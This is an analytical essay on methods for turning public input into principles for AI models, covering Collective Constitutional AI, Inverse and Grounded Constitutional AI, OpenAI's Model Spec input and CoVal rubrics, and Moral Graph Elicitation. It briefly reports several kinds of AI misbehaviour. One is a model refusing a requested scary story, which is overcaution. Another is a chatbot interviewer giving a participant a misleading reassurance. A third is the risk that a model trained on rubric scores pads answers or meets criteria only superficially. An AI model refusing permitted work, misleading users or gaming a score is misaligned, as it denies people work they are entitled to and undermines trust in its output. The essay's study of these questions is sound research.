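Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilots without that filter had attracted a lot of spam. Participants used Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's short statements. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants could add their own after casting 30 votes. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements, and requests that no constitution could fulfill, such as having the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

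To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each statement a score:

> group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81. One with 95% in one group and 60% in the other scores only 0.57, so a large majority can't easily outvote a smaller group. The researchers set the cutoff at 0.723 to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, so that training would go smoothly. The cutoff doesn't represent any particular standard of public support. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 instructions for choosing between responses.

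The rule favors statements vague enough for everyone to accept. The final principles include choosing the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable", which people can endorse while picturing quite different behavior. Statements that favored one side of a trade-off did worse. One put the common good above individual rights, another put individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither reached the cutoff. Huang and colleagues found little polarization in the votes and hoped this meant that public input could transcend partisan divides, but it may be partly because the statements didn't cover the hard questions.

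Rewording also made some statements more demanding. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Someone who agrees with the original may think most answers are already respectful enough, but the new version always favors the more respectful answer. Another principle was to choose the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's principles refused, while a comparison model wrote one. Probably few voters wanted this, although the researchers had designed their prompts to bring out differences between the models.

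The comparison model's training differed only in using Anthropic's existing constitution. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two were almost equally good at language and math. Human raters found them about equally helpful but rated the comparison model slightly better on harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, or about 53% of comparisons won. Oddly, the public's model was slightly worse at reproducing Americans' answers to political survey questions, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. None of these tests measured how well the model followed its principles, or whether the participants would have liked the result.

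A vote for a general statement is decent evidence that the voter endorses a value but, as the PRISM ratings suggest, much weaker evidence of how the voter would judge a specific case. The participant who objects only to jokes about her own party could sincerely vote for "The AI must be fair and impartial", which is close to one of the final principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could have shown participants examples of model behavior.

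Participants in this process don't judge cases, so there are no recorded judgments for them to rationalize. But they arrive with reactions to chatbots they have used. That same participant might submit "The AI should never provide misinformation" because of the joke about her senator. Other people, who have never seen the joke, would agree for good reasons of their own. Her rationalization would then have produced a reasonable rule with real public support, and nobody could tell from the votes that she wanted something else from it.

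### Working backward from choices

Findeis and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting from a set of choices and looking for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those choices as possible.

A language model first receives a pair of responses and the person's choice between them, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite response. Software groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group at random. For every pair, the language model then records which response better fits each remaining principle, or that the principle is irrelevant. The algorithm normally drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of choices they predict correctly minus the number they get wrong, and the top few become the constitution.

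A language model might reproduce people's choices simply because it would make similar ones without any principles. To rule this out, Findeis and colleagues reversed the choices in one dataset, so that the worse response counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution but 66% with one derived from 65 other reversed choices, so the principles did carry information about the choices.

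People don't have to explain themselves, so this method can find patterns that nobody would mention in a survey. Findeis and colleagues tested some unflattering principles on thousands of real choices. In PRISM, a preference for numbered lists predicted 72% of the choices where it was relevant. A preference for the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted 58%, and the language model rated it relevant to nearly every pair. That wording is misleading, because few of PRISM's short answers can have been overly long. The language model probably just picked the longer response in each pair, and a developer who took the principle literally would wrongly conclude that people enjoy padding.

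### Why the same choices fit different principles

Bell and colleagues illustrate a deeper problem with an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators choose between AI responses and explain their choices in writing. A user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologizes for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. A longer one offers to help, identifies the two unfamiliar words, and asks what they mean. The annotator preferred the longer response.

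The annotator's explanation was about tone. The shorter response came across as "a little snarky", and its request for English seemed dismissive. Without that explanation, the obvious guess would be that the annotator wanted more detail. The choice fits both a principle about tone and one about detail, even though the two can conflict in other cases, such as when a long answer is condescending and a short one is kind. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for evidence that is compatible with several explanations and can't settle which is right.

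Collecting more choices helps only if some of them are cases where the possible explanations predict different answers. Suppose someone cares only about tone, but the more considerate response is also the more detailed one in 95 of 100 pairs. Only the other five pairs can distinguish a preference for considerate responses from a preference for detailed ones. If she follows her preference 80% of the time, there is about a 6% chance that detail will predict her choices better than tone does. An algorithm that tests more principles is more likely to find a wrong one that fits her choices better by chance.

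In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used two language models to derive constitutions from the same PRISM choices. The constitutions effectively tied, predicting 65.7% and 66.0% of 400 new choices. One favored responses that show understanding of the user's concern and pay attention to relationships. The other favored inviting the user to say more, and also had some odd principles, such as including "practical cashflow management advice". Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the scores were so close, so it doesn't show how often such ties occur. But a developer could publish either list as "what the public wants" and point to equally good evidence.

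The same list of principles can be applied in different ways. Clifford and colleagues compared giving a language model the whole constitution with taking a simple majority vote in which each relevant principle counts once. The two methods chose the same response only 73% of the time, on average across three datasets and six language models. The language model also predicted people's choices more accurately (64.5% against 60.7%), perhaps because it filled gaps in the constitution with its own preferences. If so, some of its accuracy comes from the model rather than the principles.

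When Clifford and colleagues discarded weak principles and rewrote others using examples of their failures, agreement between the two methods rose to 78%, and the difference in accuracy shrank to about one percentage point. But different language models still interpreted the same principles differently. With the original wording, two models that both considered a principle relevant agreed on which response it favored 72% of the time. A single model repeating the task gave the same answer about 81% of the time.

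The constitution from Collective Constitutional AI has the same gap. One of its principles favors the response most likely to go along with a conversation "without filter", while others favor the least toxic and least scary response. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts.

Language models may also be poor at guessing people's grounds for a judgment. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave people and language models 500 short moral cases. The three strongest models matched the majority verdict in 88% to 89% of cases. Respondents who judged an everyday act wrong also selected one or more principles to explain why. The researchers measured the overlap between two respondents by dividing the number of principles both selected by the number either selected. It averaged 0.35 between a person and a model, 0.42 between two people,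 and 0.69 between two of the strongest models.

People differed a good deal from one another, so the gap between people and models is modest. The similarity among models is more worrying, because a model asked to explain thousands of human choices may keep proposing the same few grounds. In one case, someone at a toll booth claims not to have to pay cash because the car is stolen. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people who judged the case called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. This is only indirect evidence about Inverse Constitutional AI, because the models gave grounds for their own verdicts instead of inferring the grounds for someone else's. The study also had only five human annotators, all from broadly similar Central European backgrounds.

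### Starting from written reasons

Grounded Constitutional AI replaces the language model's guess with what the annotator wrote. Bell and colleagues took explanations from HelpSteer2 and had a language model rephrase each one as a principle. They grouped similar principles, and had a language model summarize the five most typical in each group. To score a summary, they applied it to people's choices:

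> score = correct predictions ÷ (choices where the principle is relevant + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator lowers scores most for principles that rarely apply. A principle that is relevant to ten choices and predicts them all scores 10 ÷ 19, or 0.53, while one that predicts 350 of 500 relevant choices scores 350 ÷ 509, or 0.69.

Explanations of everyday choices seldom mention dangers that a well-behaved chatbot has already learned to avoid. Bell and colleagues searched for words related to fairness and found them in 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 explanations, but in 11.5% of the instructions that PRISM participants wrote for an imaginary AI. They therefore took half of their ten principles from those instructions. They had no choices to use in scoring this half, so they favored groups of closely similar statements as a rough sign of consensus. That seems a poor substitute, because a stock phrase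 used by a few people could outscore a much more common worry that everyone words differently.

To evaluate the result, 51 Americans compared the grounded constitution with one that Bell and colleagues had made by the inverse method.

| Question | Preferred grounded | Preferred inverse | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you personally prefer? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which is better for governing AI in the US? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
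| Which has the better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which could a diverse community accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |

This is a clear win, but it is weak evidence about the value of written reasons for choices. The inverse constitution came only from HelpSteer2, and nearly all of its ten principles are about clarity, detail and helpfulness. The grounded constitution also drew on PRISM, and its principles include avoiding false or harmful information and acting without bias. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the grounded constitution. These people may well have been responding to principles drawn from the general statements, which the inverse method never received. A fairer test would give both constitutions the same five general principles, so that they differed only in whether the other five came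 from written reasons.

Another 50 people rated principles one at a time, without knowing which constitution each came from, and the advantage disappeared. Average personal agreement was 4.4 out of 5 for the grounded principles and 4.6 for the inverse ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Bell and colleagues infer that a constitution has value as a whole beyond that of its individual principles. A simpler explanation is that almost any sensible principle sounds good on its own, and people notice that a list leaves out safety only when they see it beside one that includes it.

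The participants' preference is also a stated endorsement. They read two lists of ten sentences and saw no responses from a model trained on either, so their answers show which list they thought should govern an AI. That matters for legitimacy, but they might still dislike the behavior the list produces. Their explanations call for the same caution as any others. The most common reason for a personal preference was factual accuracy, which 19 of the 51 people gave. But among the people who rated principles individually, the one about factual accuracy came only tenth out of 20. This doesn't prove rationalization, since the groups answered different questions and nearly all the principles scored well, but accuracy is an easy reason to think of when someone asks for one.

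Bell and colleagues trained a small model on each constitution and tested it on 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behavior. They coded the responses themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of those from the grounded model, compared with 37% of those from the inverse model. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and bias were nearly identical. So the choice of constitution probably affected safety, though the general principles may again be the reason. Bell and colleagues call their constitutions candidates, which the people concerned should discuss and ratify before anyone uses them.

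### Whether the written reason was the real one

Bell and colleagues describe the comment about snark as the annotator's "actual reasons". Their method depends on that assumption, which they did not test. The comment is believable because it refers to particular words that many readers would find rude. But the annotator could have preferred the longer response for its length, then looked for a fault in the shorter one. In Wu's experiment with swapped responses, some people cited accurate details in support of a response they had rejected.

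Some evidence also supports the assumption. People choosing homes reported fairly accurately what had mattered to them, and PRISM participants who asked for shorter answers gave less credit for length in other conversations. Many HelpSteer2 explanations are probably true, and using them will probably often work better than having a language model guess the reasons. Bell and colleagues make a similar claim, that written reasons bring a constitution closer to the principles annotators used, though they accept that several constitutions could still fit the same choices.

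The scoring step offers some protection, since a principle is kept only if it predicts choices. But it pools everyone's choices and never compares an annotator's reasons with that annotator's own choices. Suppose one annotator always writes about tone but always chooses the longer response. The principle about tone can still score well because other annotators do care about tone. The method would not detect that this principle, which might be a good one for the group, misdescribes what this annotator values.

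### How rephrasing can strengthen a weak reason

Annotators' comments need some rephrasing, because a comment about a flurk can't serve as a general rule. Bell and colleagues told the language model to leave out the specific things an annotator had discussed and capture the "large ideas" instead. This removes the details needed to check the annotator's reason against their choice.

In one example, a user asks a chatbot to explain a topic in depth but doesn't say which topic. One response asks which topic the user means. The other also asks, then lists how it will explain the topic. An annotator called the second response "slightly better" because its plan was more structured and detailed. The language model turned this into an instruction to provide "a clear and detailed plan or outline to enhance helpfulness". A slight preference in an unusual situation became an unqualified rule, and applying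 it to simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Peru is, would be irritating.

A rationalization can gain authority in the same way. The participant who rejected the joke about her own senator wrote that it "could misinform". A language model might rephrase this as "Avoid content that could mislead readers" and group it with comments from people who had caught false medical claims. The resulting principle would no longer mention jokes or senators, but it would probably predict choices well, because people do reject false medical claims. Including her comment would do little harm to the principle, since the other comments would support it anyway, but anyone who counted the comments behind it would count her as a supporter.

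The harm is greater when everyone in a group shares a rationalization. Suppose a survey offers supporters of one party 100 choices between a political joke and a polite refusal. They reject every joke about their own party, writing that it could misinform, and accept every joke about the other party. A language model summarizes their comments as "Avoid jokes that could misinform" and rates the refusal as the better fit every time. If 80 of the jokes are about their own party, the principle predicts 80 choices correctly and scores 80 ÷ 109, or 0.73. If the jokes are evenly divided between the parties, it predicts only 50 and scores 0.46. The participants have the same bias and give the same reason in both surveys, so whether their rationalization gets into the constitution depends on which jokes the organizers happened to show them.

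## Rankings explained by written criteria in OpenAI's public input

OpenAI's 2025 study collected the data needed to check each annotator's reasons against that annotator's own choices, a check that Grounded Constitutional AI never makes. OpenAI used the results to propose changes to its Model Spec, and later to build rubrics meant to capture the values behind people's rankings.

### What participants did

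OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write their explanations in their native language. The prompts covered questions on which people reasonably disagree, such as whether the world should stop eating beef, and models generated four responses with different opinions for each prompt. Participants completed 5 to 20 prompts and typically spent about 22 minutes on each, so they probably took more care than most people who rate chatbot answers.

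For each prompt, participants flagged any of the four responses they found unacceptable. They ranked the responses by personal preference and explained the ranking, then did the same for what would be best for the world. After both rankings, they rated six criteria that the researchers had prepared, on a scale from −10 to 10. The sign showed whether a response should or should not meet the criterion, and the size showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Other participants didn't see these, so each has only its author's rating.

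Some explanations are unreliable. One participant ranked four answers about whether illegal immigrants take jobs from citizens and gave first place to one that defends a free market in labor. The participant explained that this answer "clearly states" that immigrants apply for jobs and provide the necessary documents. None of the four answers describes anyone providing documents, and the participant had just flagged the top-ranked answer as unacceptable. This may have been a mix-up, but a developer who read only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

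Participants may also have formed many of their preferences on the spot. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, and in 41% of the assessments, participants said they were not at all likely to ask a chatbot a question like the one they were assessing.

### How rankings became proposed changes

Participants did not have to read the Model Spec, so OpenAI built a Model Spec Ranker to find out where they disagreed with it. The ranker was a reasoning model that ranked the same four responses as the participants, according to the document. When GPT-5 Thinking was the ranker, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

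The 80% figure is an imperfect measure of support for the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably affects how it interprets the document. A ranker that relied partly on what people usually like, instead of on the document, would also often match their rankings.

OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In the automated loop, a reasoning model examined the rankings and explanations, proposed new wording, and tested it by having the ranker apply the revised document. It kept proposals that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. One version of the loop read large batches of conversations and another read one at a time, but their proposals overlapped substantially.

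In the other loop, a researcher read the data and drafted changes. A reasoning model then classified each change by whether participants' explanations supported it, contradicted it, or did not address it. The researcher could notice things the automated loop missed, for example that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read all the comments from a much larger public.

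The automated loop tests proposals against participants' judgments, while the researcher-led loop tests them against participants' stated reasons. If many participants rejected jokes about their own party and wrote that the jokes could misinform, the researcher-led loop would find plenty of support for a rule against misleading jokes. The automated loop might show that this reason didn't explain the rejections, but only if some of the jokes were clearly labeled as satire. It would also accept any wording that improved the match with judgments, whether or not anyone cared about what the wording said. Putting every proposal through both checks would take little extra work.

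Neither check involves asking the participants. OpenAI did not show them the final proposals, and it accepts that learning what they really wanted would require consulting them again about each change and its effects on the model.

The proposals also had to pass internal review, where OpenAI weighed them against safety policy, products under development, and risks that the survey could not reveal. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience". It declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support from participants, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research.

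The concern about targeting is a good reason to reject the proposal, even though rejecting a popular proposal looks undemocratic. Participants ranked responses to one user's request at a time. A person can see no harm in one message written to persuade one voter and still object to a system that writes ten million of them, and no survey question covered such a system.

### How CoVal scores a response

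*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the criteria into a public dataset. The name is short for "crowd-originated, values-aware rubrics", and the stated aim is to "elicit the values that drive preferences over model responses", which this report calls operative values. The rubrics are supposed to explain why people ranked the responses as they did.

The full rubric for a prompt contains nearly everything participants rated or wrote. Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove criteria that were off-topic, unclear, contradictory or excessively subjective, which left 986 prompts with an average of 15.4 criteria each. A response earns or loses points for every criterion it meets:

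> contribution of a criterion = average rating × fourth root of the number of raters
>
> score = sum of the contributions of all criteria the response meets ÷ highest achievable score

In an invented case, a user asks a chatbot whether to quit a job, and the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Contribution if met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the financial risk | +6 | 16 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
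| Suggests talking to a partner first | +10 | 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Mocks the user | −4 | 16 | −4 × 2 = −8 |

The best possible response meets the first two criteria, avoids the third, and earns 22 points. A response that meets only the first scores 12 ÷ 22, or about 0.55. If it also mocks the user, it scores 4 ÷ 22, or about 0.18.

The fourth root is a compromise between ignoring the number of raters and multiplying by it. With plain averages, the lone author's criterion would outweigh the one that 16 people rated, 10 to 6. Multiplying by the number of raters would give the larger group's criterion 96 points to the author's 10, and almost no criterion written by a participant would matter.

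The compromise still favors the criteria the researchers supplied. If 16 people rate six supplied criteria and write nine of their own, and all the criteria have the same average rating, the supplied ones receive 12 of every 21 points.

Averages can also hide disagreement. The +6 in the table could come from 16 people who all chose 6, or from 12 who chose 10 and four who chose −6. If eight people chose 10 and eight chose −10, the criterion would contribute nothing, even though everyone gave it the strongest rating possible. Hitzig and colleagues warn that any single score imposes some compromise on people who disagree, and they released the individual ratings so that others can try different formulas.

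The core rubric is a shorter version with up to four criteria per prompt. Language models, with human review, reworded every criterion as something a response should do, merged those that overlapped, and picked the highest-rated ones that were compatible. A response's score is the share of these criteria it meets.

Shortening a rubric can change what readers infer about people's motives. One prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full rubric includes a positively rated criterion that the response should "state a clear moral objection" to discriminating against women. It also includes one for a neutral tone that doesn't scold. Neither is in the core rubric, under which the response should warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, point out the business advantages of women in leadership, and avoid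 encouraging job advertisements aimed only at men. Someone who saw only the core rubric could easily conclude that participants cared more about lawsuits and profits than about whether discrimination is wrong.

### How well the scores predicted rankings

To test the rubrics, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank responses to 140 of the prompts. 685 had taken part in the original study and returned to prompts they had seen before. The other 297 were new and came from 31 countries. Each person ranked three responses to a prompt. The first was the response that the original participants had liked best. A language model made the second by rewriting the first up to three times, each time to satisfy another criterion from the full rubric. It made the third with the same number of rewrites but without the rubric, aiming only for general helpfulness and clarity.

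When two responses had different scores and a participant preferred one of them, they chose the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. This held for both rubrics and both groups of participants. The result for the new participants is reassuring because they could not have been repeating criteria they remembered.

The scores did better at predicting the order that emerged from averaging everyone's rankings. In the original study, they had matched the crowd's order less well:

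| Responses ranked | Pairs in the same order as the crowd, full rubric | Core rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Three per prompt, validation study | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Four per prompt, original study | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Guessing would be 50% accurate. The gap between 60% accuracy for individuals and 75% for the crowd mostly reflects disagreement among people. Suppose 70% of people prefer the same response in every pair. A rubric that picks the majority's favorite three times out of four would match 60% of individual choices (0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30). Two people chosen at random would agree only 58% of the time (0.70² + 0.30²). So 60% accuracy may be about as good as using one person's choice to predict another's, which is respectable for contested questions.

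The lower figures from the original study are harder to explain. Those rankings came from the same people who rated the criteria, and they had just read the responses, so the match should have been at least as close. Hitzig and colleagues caution against a direct comparison because the original responses had a wider range of scores. But they also found that larger score differences predict preferences more reliably, so a wider range should have made the match closer.

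Two other differences may account for it. First, the original responses took different sides on contested questions, while the validation responses were all versions of one popular response. A rubric that averages everyone's ratings may have been a poor guide to which side would win. Second, a model had written one of the three validation responses to satisfy the criteria. If rewriting made responses clearer or more detailed, people may have preferred the rewrites for that reason, and the score would look more predictive than it was. The rewrite made without the rubric is a sensible control for this, but the headline figures pool the comparison between the two rewrites with the other comparisons. The original study produced weaker results, and it was also closer to the conflicts of values that CoVal is meant to explain. There, the full rubric got about 3.7 of every six pairs right, compared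 with three for guessing.

### Whether the criteria drove the rankings

A rubric could predict every ranking and still misidentify the reasons. Many of the criteria reward a response for including more material. The full rubric for a question about universal basic income includes criteria for statistics, pilot studies, historical examples, arguments on both sides, and an introduction on where the idea came from. A longer response will usually meet more of these, and Hitzig and colleagues note that a full score would require an overly long answer. Length was the feature most strongly associated with higher ratings in PRISM, so a rubric like this could predict rankings fairly well even if participants had no interest in statistics and just liked thorough answers.

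The order of the task adds to the doubt, because participants had ranked the responses twice and defended both rankings before they saw any criteria. They could then look for criteria that fit what they had already said. The choice blindness experiments give some reason to worry about this, though the criteria could still be accurate. Participants also gave only one set of criteria, so it is unclear whether a criterion explains the personal ranking or the one for the world.

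A participant who disliked a response without knowing why could also pick a respectable reason from the six supplied criteria. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that supplied criteria may anchor people's answers or omit concerns that matter to them. Letting participants write their own criteria first would reduce the anchoring, but more of the criteria would be vague.

Vague criteria may be closer to participants' real reasons. Before starting, participants took a quiz that taught them to distinguish objective criteria from subjective ones and specific criteria from generic ones. The researchers later removed criteria that were too subjective to apply. This makes sense for building a scoring tool, but a participant whose real reason was that a response felt cold learns to write something easier to check, such as "offers a helpline number". The rubric then records a preference for helpline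 numbers instead of warmth.

The task asked what a good response should do or avoid, which is a question about the values participants endorse, not about what caused their rankings. For many participants the two will match, but one who objects only to jokes about her own party could sincerely give +10 to "does not mislead readers". Each of CoVal's criteria applies to a single prompt, so nobody would see how she rates the same criterion when the joke is about the other party. The narrowness would at least keep her criterion from becoming a general rule about jokes.

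Calling the criteria "values" adds to the confusion, and loose use of the word is common in this field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found that 79% of the papers it surveyed on aligning models with values neither defined nor described the term, and that many used it interchangeably with "preferences". One of CoVal's core criteria, for a response to a parent who wants to talk to a child about being gay, calls for at least three conversation starters and a short script. These are useful features, but the criterion does not identify the value behind them, which might be kindness, practicality, or respect for a nervous parent.

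The data would support a more direct test of self-insight than the validation study's. Hitzig and colleagues scored responses with the crowd's average ratings, which tested how well a group's criteria predict rankings. A researcher could instead score the four original responses with each participant's own ratings of the six supplied criteria and check whether those scores predict that participant's ranking better than another participant's ratings do. A person who completed 20 prompts ranked 120 pairs of responses, compared with the 100 choices each participant made in the studies of homes and movies, although the six pairs from one ranking are not independent. If people's own ratings predicted their rankings no better than another participant's did, the criteria would mostly reflect shared ideas about what makes a response good.

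### Criteria as a record that people can check

Hitzig and colleagues make a more modest claim when they write that CoVal offers "inspectable claims about what mattered". This claim is easier to defend, and it may be the best argument for the method. A ranking gives critics little to dispute, but they can reject, reweight or test a written criterion.

In their example of the parent, Hitzig and colleagues report that GPT-5-Chat met two of the four core criteria, for a score of 0.50, and that GPT-5-Thinking met all four. Both models supposedly met the criterion of affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate, morally and socially, as heterosexual ones. It is hard to find that affirmation in GPT-5-Chat's response, which suggests wording such as "we believe X, but not everyone shares our belief". Without that credit, its score would be 0.25. Another criterion requires a neutral tone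 that avoids expressing personal opinions, which seems to conflict with the affirmation even though core criteria are supposed to be compatible. Readers can spot both problems because the criteria, responses and scores are public. They can also drop a criterion they consider inappropriate and see whether the same model still scores higher, as Hitzig and colleagues suggest.

Training a model on the score would still be risky despite this openness. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the model could learn to pad its answers or meet criteria only superficially, and that training could amplify biased or harmful criteria. They present CoVal mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis, and say that about 1,000 people and 1,000 prompts cannot support strong claims about people in general. On their account, a high score shows agreement with these participants under one scoring rule rather than objective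 quality.

Public input remains one of several influences on the Model Spec. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was investing in collective alignment, but it listed public feedback as one of the usual causes of updates, alongside problems that staff notice, changes in safety policy, and new products. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff approves the final text. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. Readers would struggle to trace a participant's request for three conversation starters to such a broad value, or to tell whether the request had any effect, unless OpenAI published the rankings, comments and criteria behind each change.

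## Interviewing people about what they attend to

Participants in OpenAI's survey had to turn their own reactions into criteria. In Moral Graph Elicitation, a chatbot does this instead, interviewing each person and writing up what they seem to care about. The Meaning Alignment Institute developed the method with funding from OpenAI, and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes it.

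Some researchers think that slogans and ideological positions hide the values that actually guide people's choices, and that people disagree less about those values than about the slogans and positions. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to send a pregnant girl to her religious leader may want her to have a wise mentor, which people who aren't religious can also support.

### Values as things to pay attention to

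Klingefjord and colleagues use the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that guide people's choices and are not merely instrumental. If you are picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, you check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion reflects something you cherish.

They ask what a person pays attention to when choosing. They define a value as a set of things that a person attends to together, where the person considers attending to them part of living well. By this definition, "honesty" covers several values. One person attends to the limits of the evidence, another to how a listener could misread the words, and a third to whether a statement feels true in their body as they say it. A chatbot that copied the first person would hedge its claims, and one that copied the second would check that the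 user had understood.

### The interview and the values card

Participants chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks about a 10-year-old who won't do his homework. In the third, someone asks for a description of the weapons that the January 6 rioters used. The interviewer, a chatbot running on GPT-4, asked participants what ChatGPT should consider in its response.

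If a participant answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protects. It could also ask for a story about a time the participant lived by the value, or about somebody they admired for doing so. It then drafted a values card with a title, a one-line instruction and a list of things to attend to. In the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Klingefjord told the audience to ignore the title and the instruction because the list is the important part. Participants could ask for changes, and 97% ended up with a card.

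The paper includes a full transcript for the abortion question. The participant began, "Do what Jesus would want you to do. Don't do it." She added that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked about a hard decision she had faced, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said she had since matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice. The chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which instructs ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

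| What she told the chatbot | What the card contains |
|---|---|
| Life is sacred, and the baby feels pain | Nothing |
| She now thinks about how others would feel | Nothing |
| She had not fully considered the outcome | The consequences of not adhering to one's religion |
| The Bible guides her decisions | Situations where the user's beliefs guide decisions |
| The advice should apply only to Christians | Nothing |
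| Nothing about loyalty or blessing | Feelings of loyalty and blessing |

The last row may have an innocent explanation. When the software matches a new card to an existing one, it shows the participant the existing card, so the wording may have come from someone else.

The missing condition about Christians is harder to excuse, because she raised it three times. She approved the card "as long as the person is a Christian", because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide interactions with all users. She refused again. When it asked whether the card suited her own conversations with ChatGPT, she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value and left the card as it was.

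That reassurance was misleading, because the project was looking for values for one model that everyone would use. A model that followed her card would help a Muslim user be a better Muslim, which she had said she could not do. It would also help a Christian whose church permits abortion follow that church's teaching, although her opening statement was a flat "don't".

### Which value is wiser

To put the cards in order, GPT-4 then writes short stories in which someone moves from one value to another in a particular context, and participants say whether that person became wiser. In one story, a parent who used to focus on instilling discipline realizes that sparking a child's curiosity does more for the child's growth. If most participants say the parent became wiser, and few think the change goes the other way, the software draws an arrow from discipline to curiosity for that context. The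 cards and arrows together form the moral graph.

Klingefjord and colleagues rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed for web pages, in which a value gains more from beating a highly ranked value than from beating an obscure one. Suppose people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. With PageRank's usual setting, each value gets the same base score, *x*, plus 85% of the score of the value it beat:

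> B = x
>
> A = x + 0.85 × B = 1.85x
>
> D = x + 0.85 × A ≈ 2.57x

D comes first even if far more people voted for A over B than for D over A. This lets a wise but little-known value rank first, but a mistaken comparison near the top can also matter more than hundreds of sound ones below it.

The card about religious adherence lost to one called "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasizes the user's own relationship with their faith and their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues consider this progress away from ideology, and the winning card may well be a better rule for a chatbot. But it is very different from "Don't do it", and the participant's card is not evidence that she supports the winning one.

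### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people who matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and the resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterward, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. Participants also saw their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was placed fairly.

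The paper describes the 89% in two ways. An appendix presents it as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. That would be a much stronger result than people accepting that they lost a fair vote, which they can do without changing their minds.

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two deliberations, with 300 people each, on Polis, the voting platform used in Collective Constitutional AI. Their method scored higher on every question about legitimacy that they considered relevant. Some of that advantage may come from the interview itself, since people tend to enjoy voting on a list of statements less than talking about what matters to them.

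The main robustness check tested whether the method worked for people who began with slogans. A language model rated how ideological each participant's first answer was. The researchers found no correlation between these ratings and participants' answers to a survey question about whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. This result is encouraging about how partisans experienced the interview, but it is little evidence of robustness, which Klingefjord and colleagues define as resistance to outsiders who want to influence the result. Testing that would require exposing some participants to a persuasive campaign first, then checking whether their cards changed.

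Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether cards apply beyond the question that inspired them. When participants selected the values they thought wise for their chosen question, they picked 38.2% of the cards written for it and 38.3% of those written for the other two. The researchers take this as evidence that the cards generalize. It could also mean that the cards are too general to distinguish advice about abortion from advice about homework.

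### Whether the cards describe what moves people

Asking people what they attended to has some advantages over asking why they made a choice. It directs them to a particular occasion, and they may remember what they were looking at better than they can explain what caused their decision. But people can attend to things that don't affect their choice and be influenced by things they never notice, such as position in the stockings experiment.

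The definition of a value also excludes some operative values by design, because a card records only what someone endorses as part of living well. The invented participant who rejects only jokes about her own party would probably get a card about honesty or fairness, and would feel that it represented her well.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values in this form are hard to fabricate because people learn what to attend to only by acting on a value regularly. But the interview doesn't require participants to have acted on a value regularly, since those with no story of their own can describe somebody they admire. In the only personal decision in the published transcript, the participant would have acted against the value on her card.

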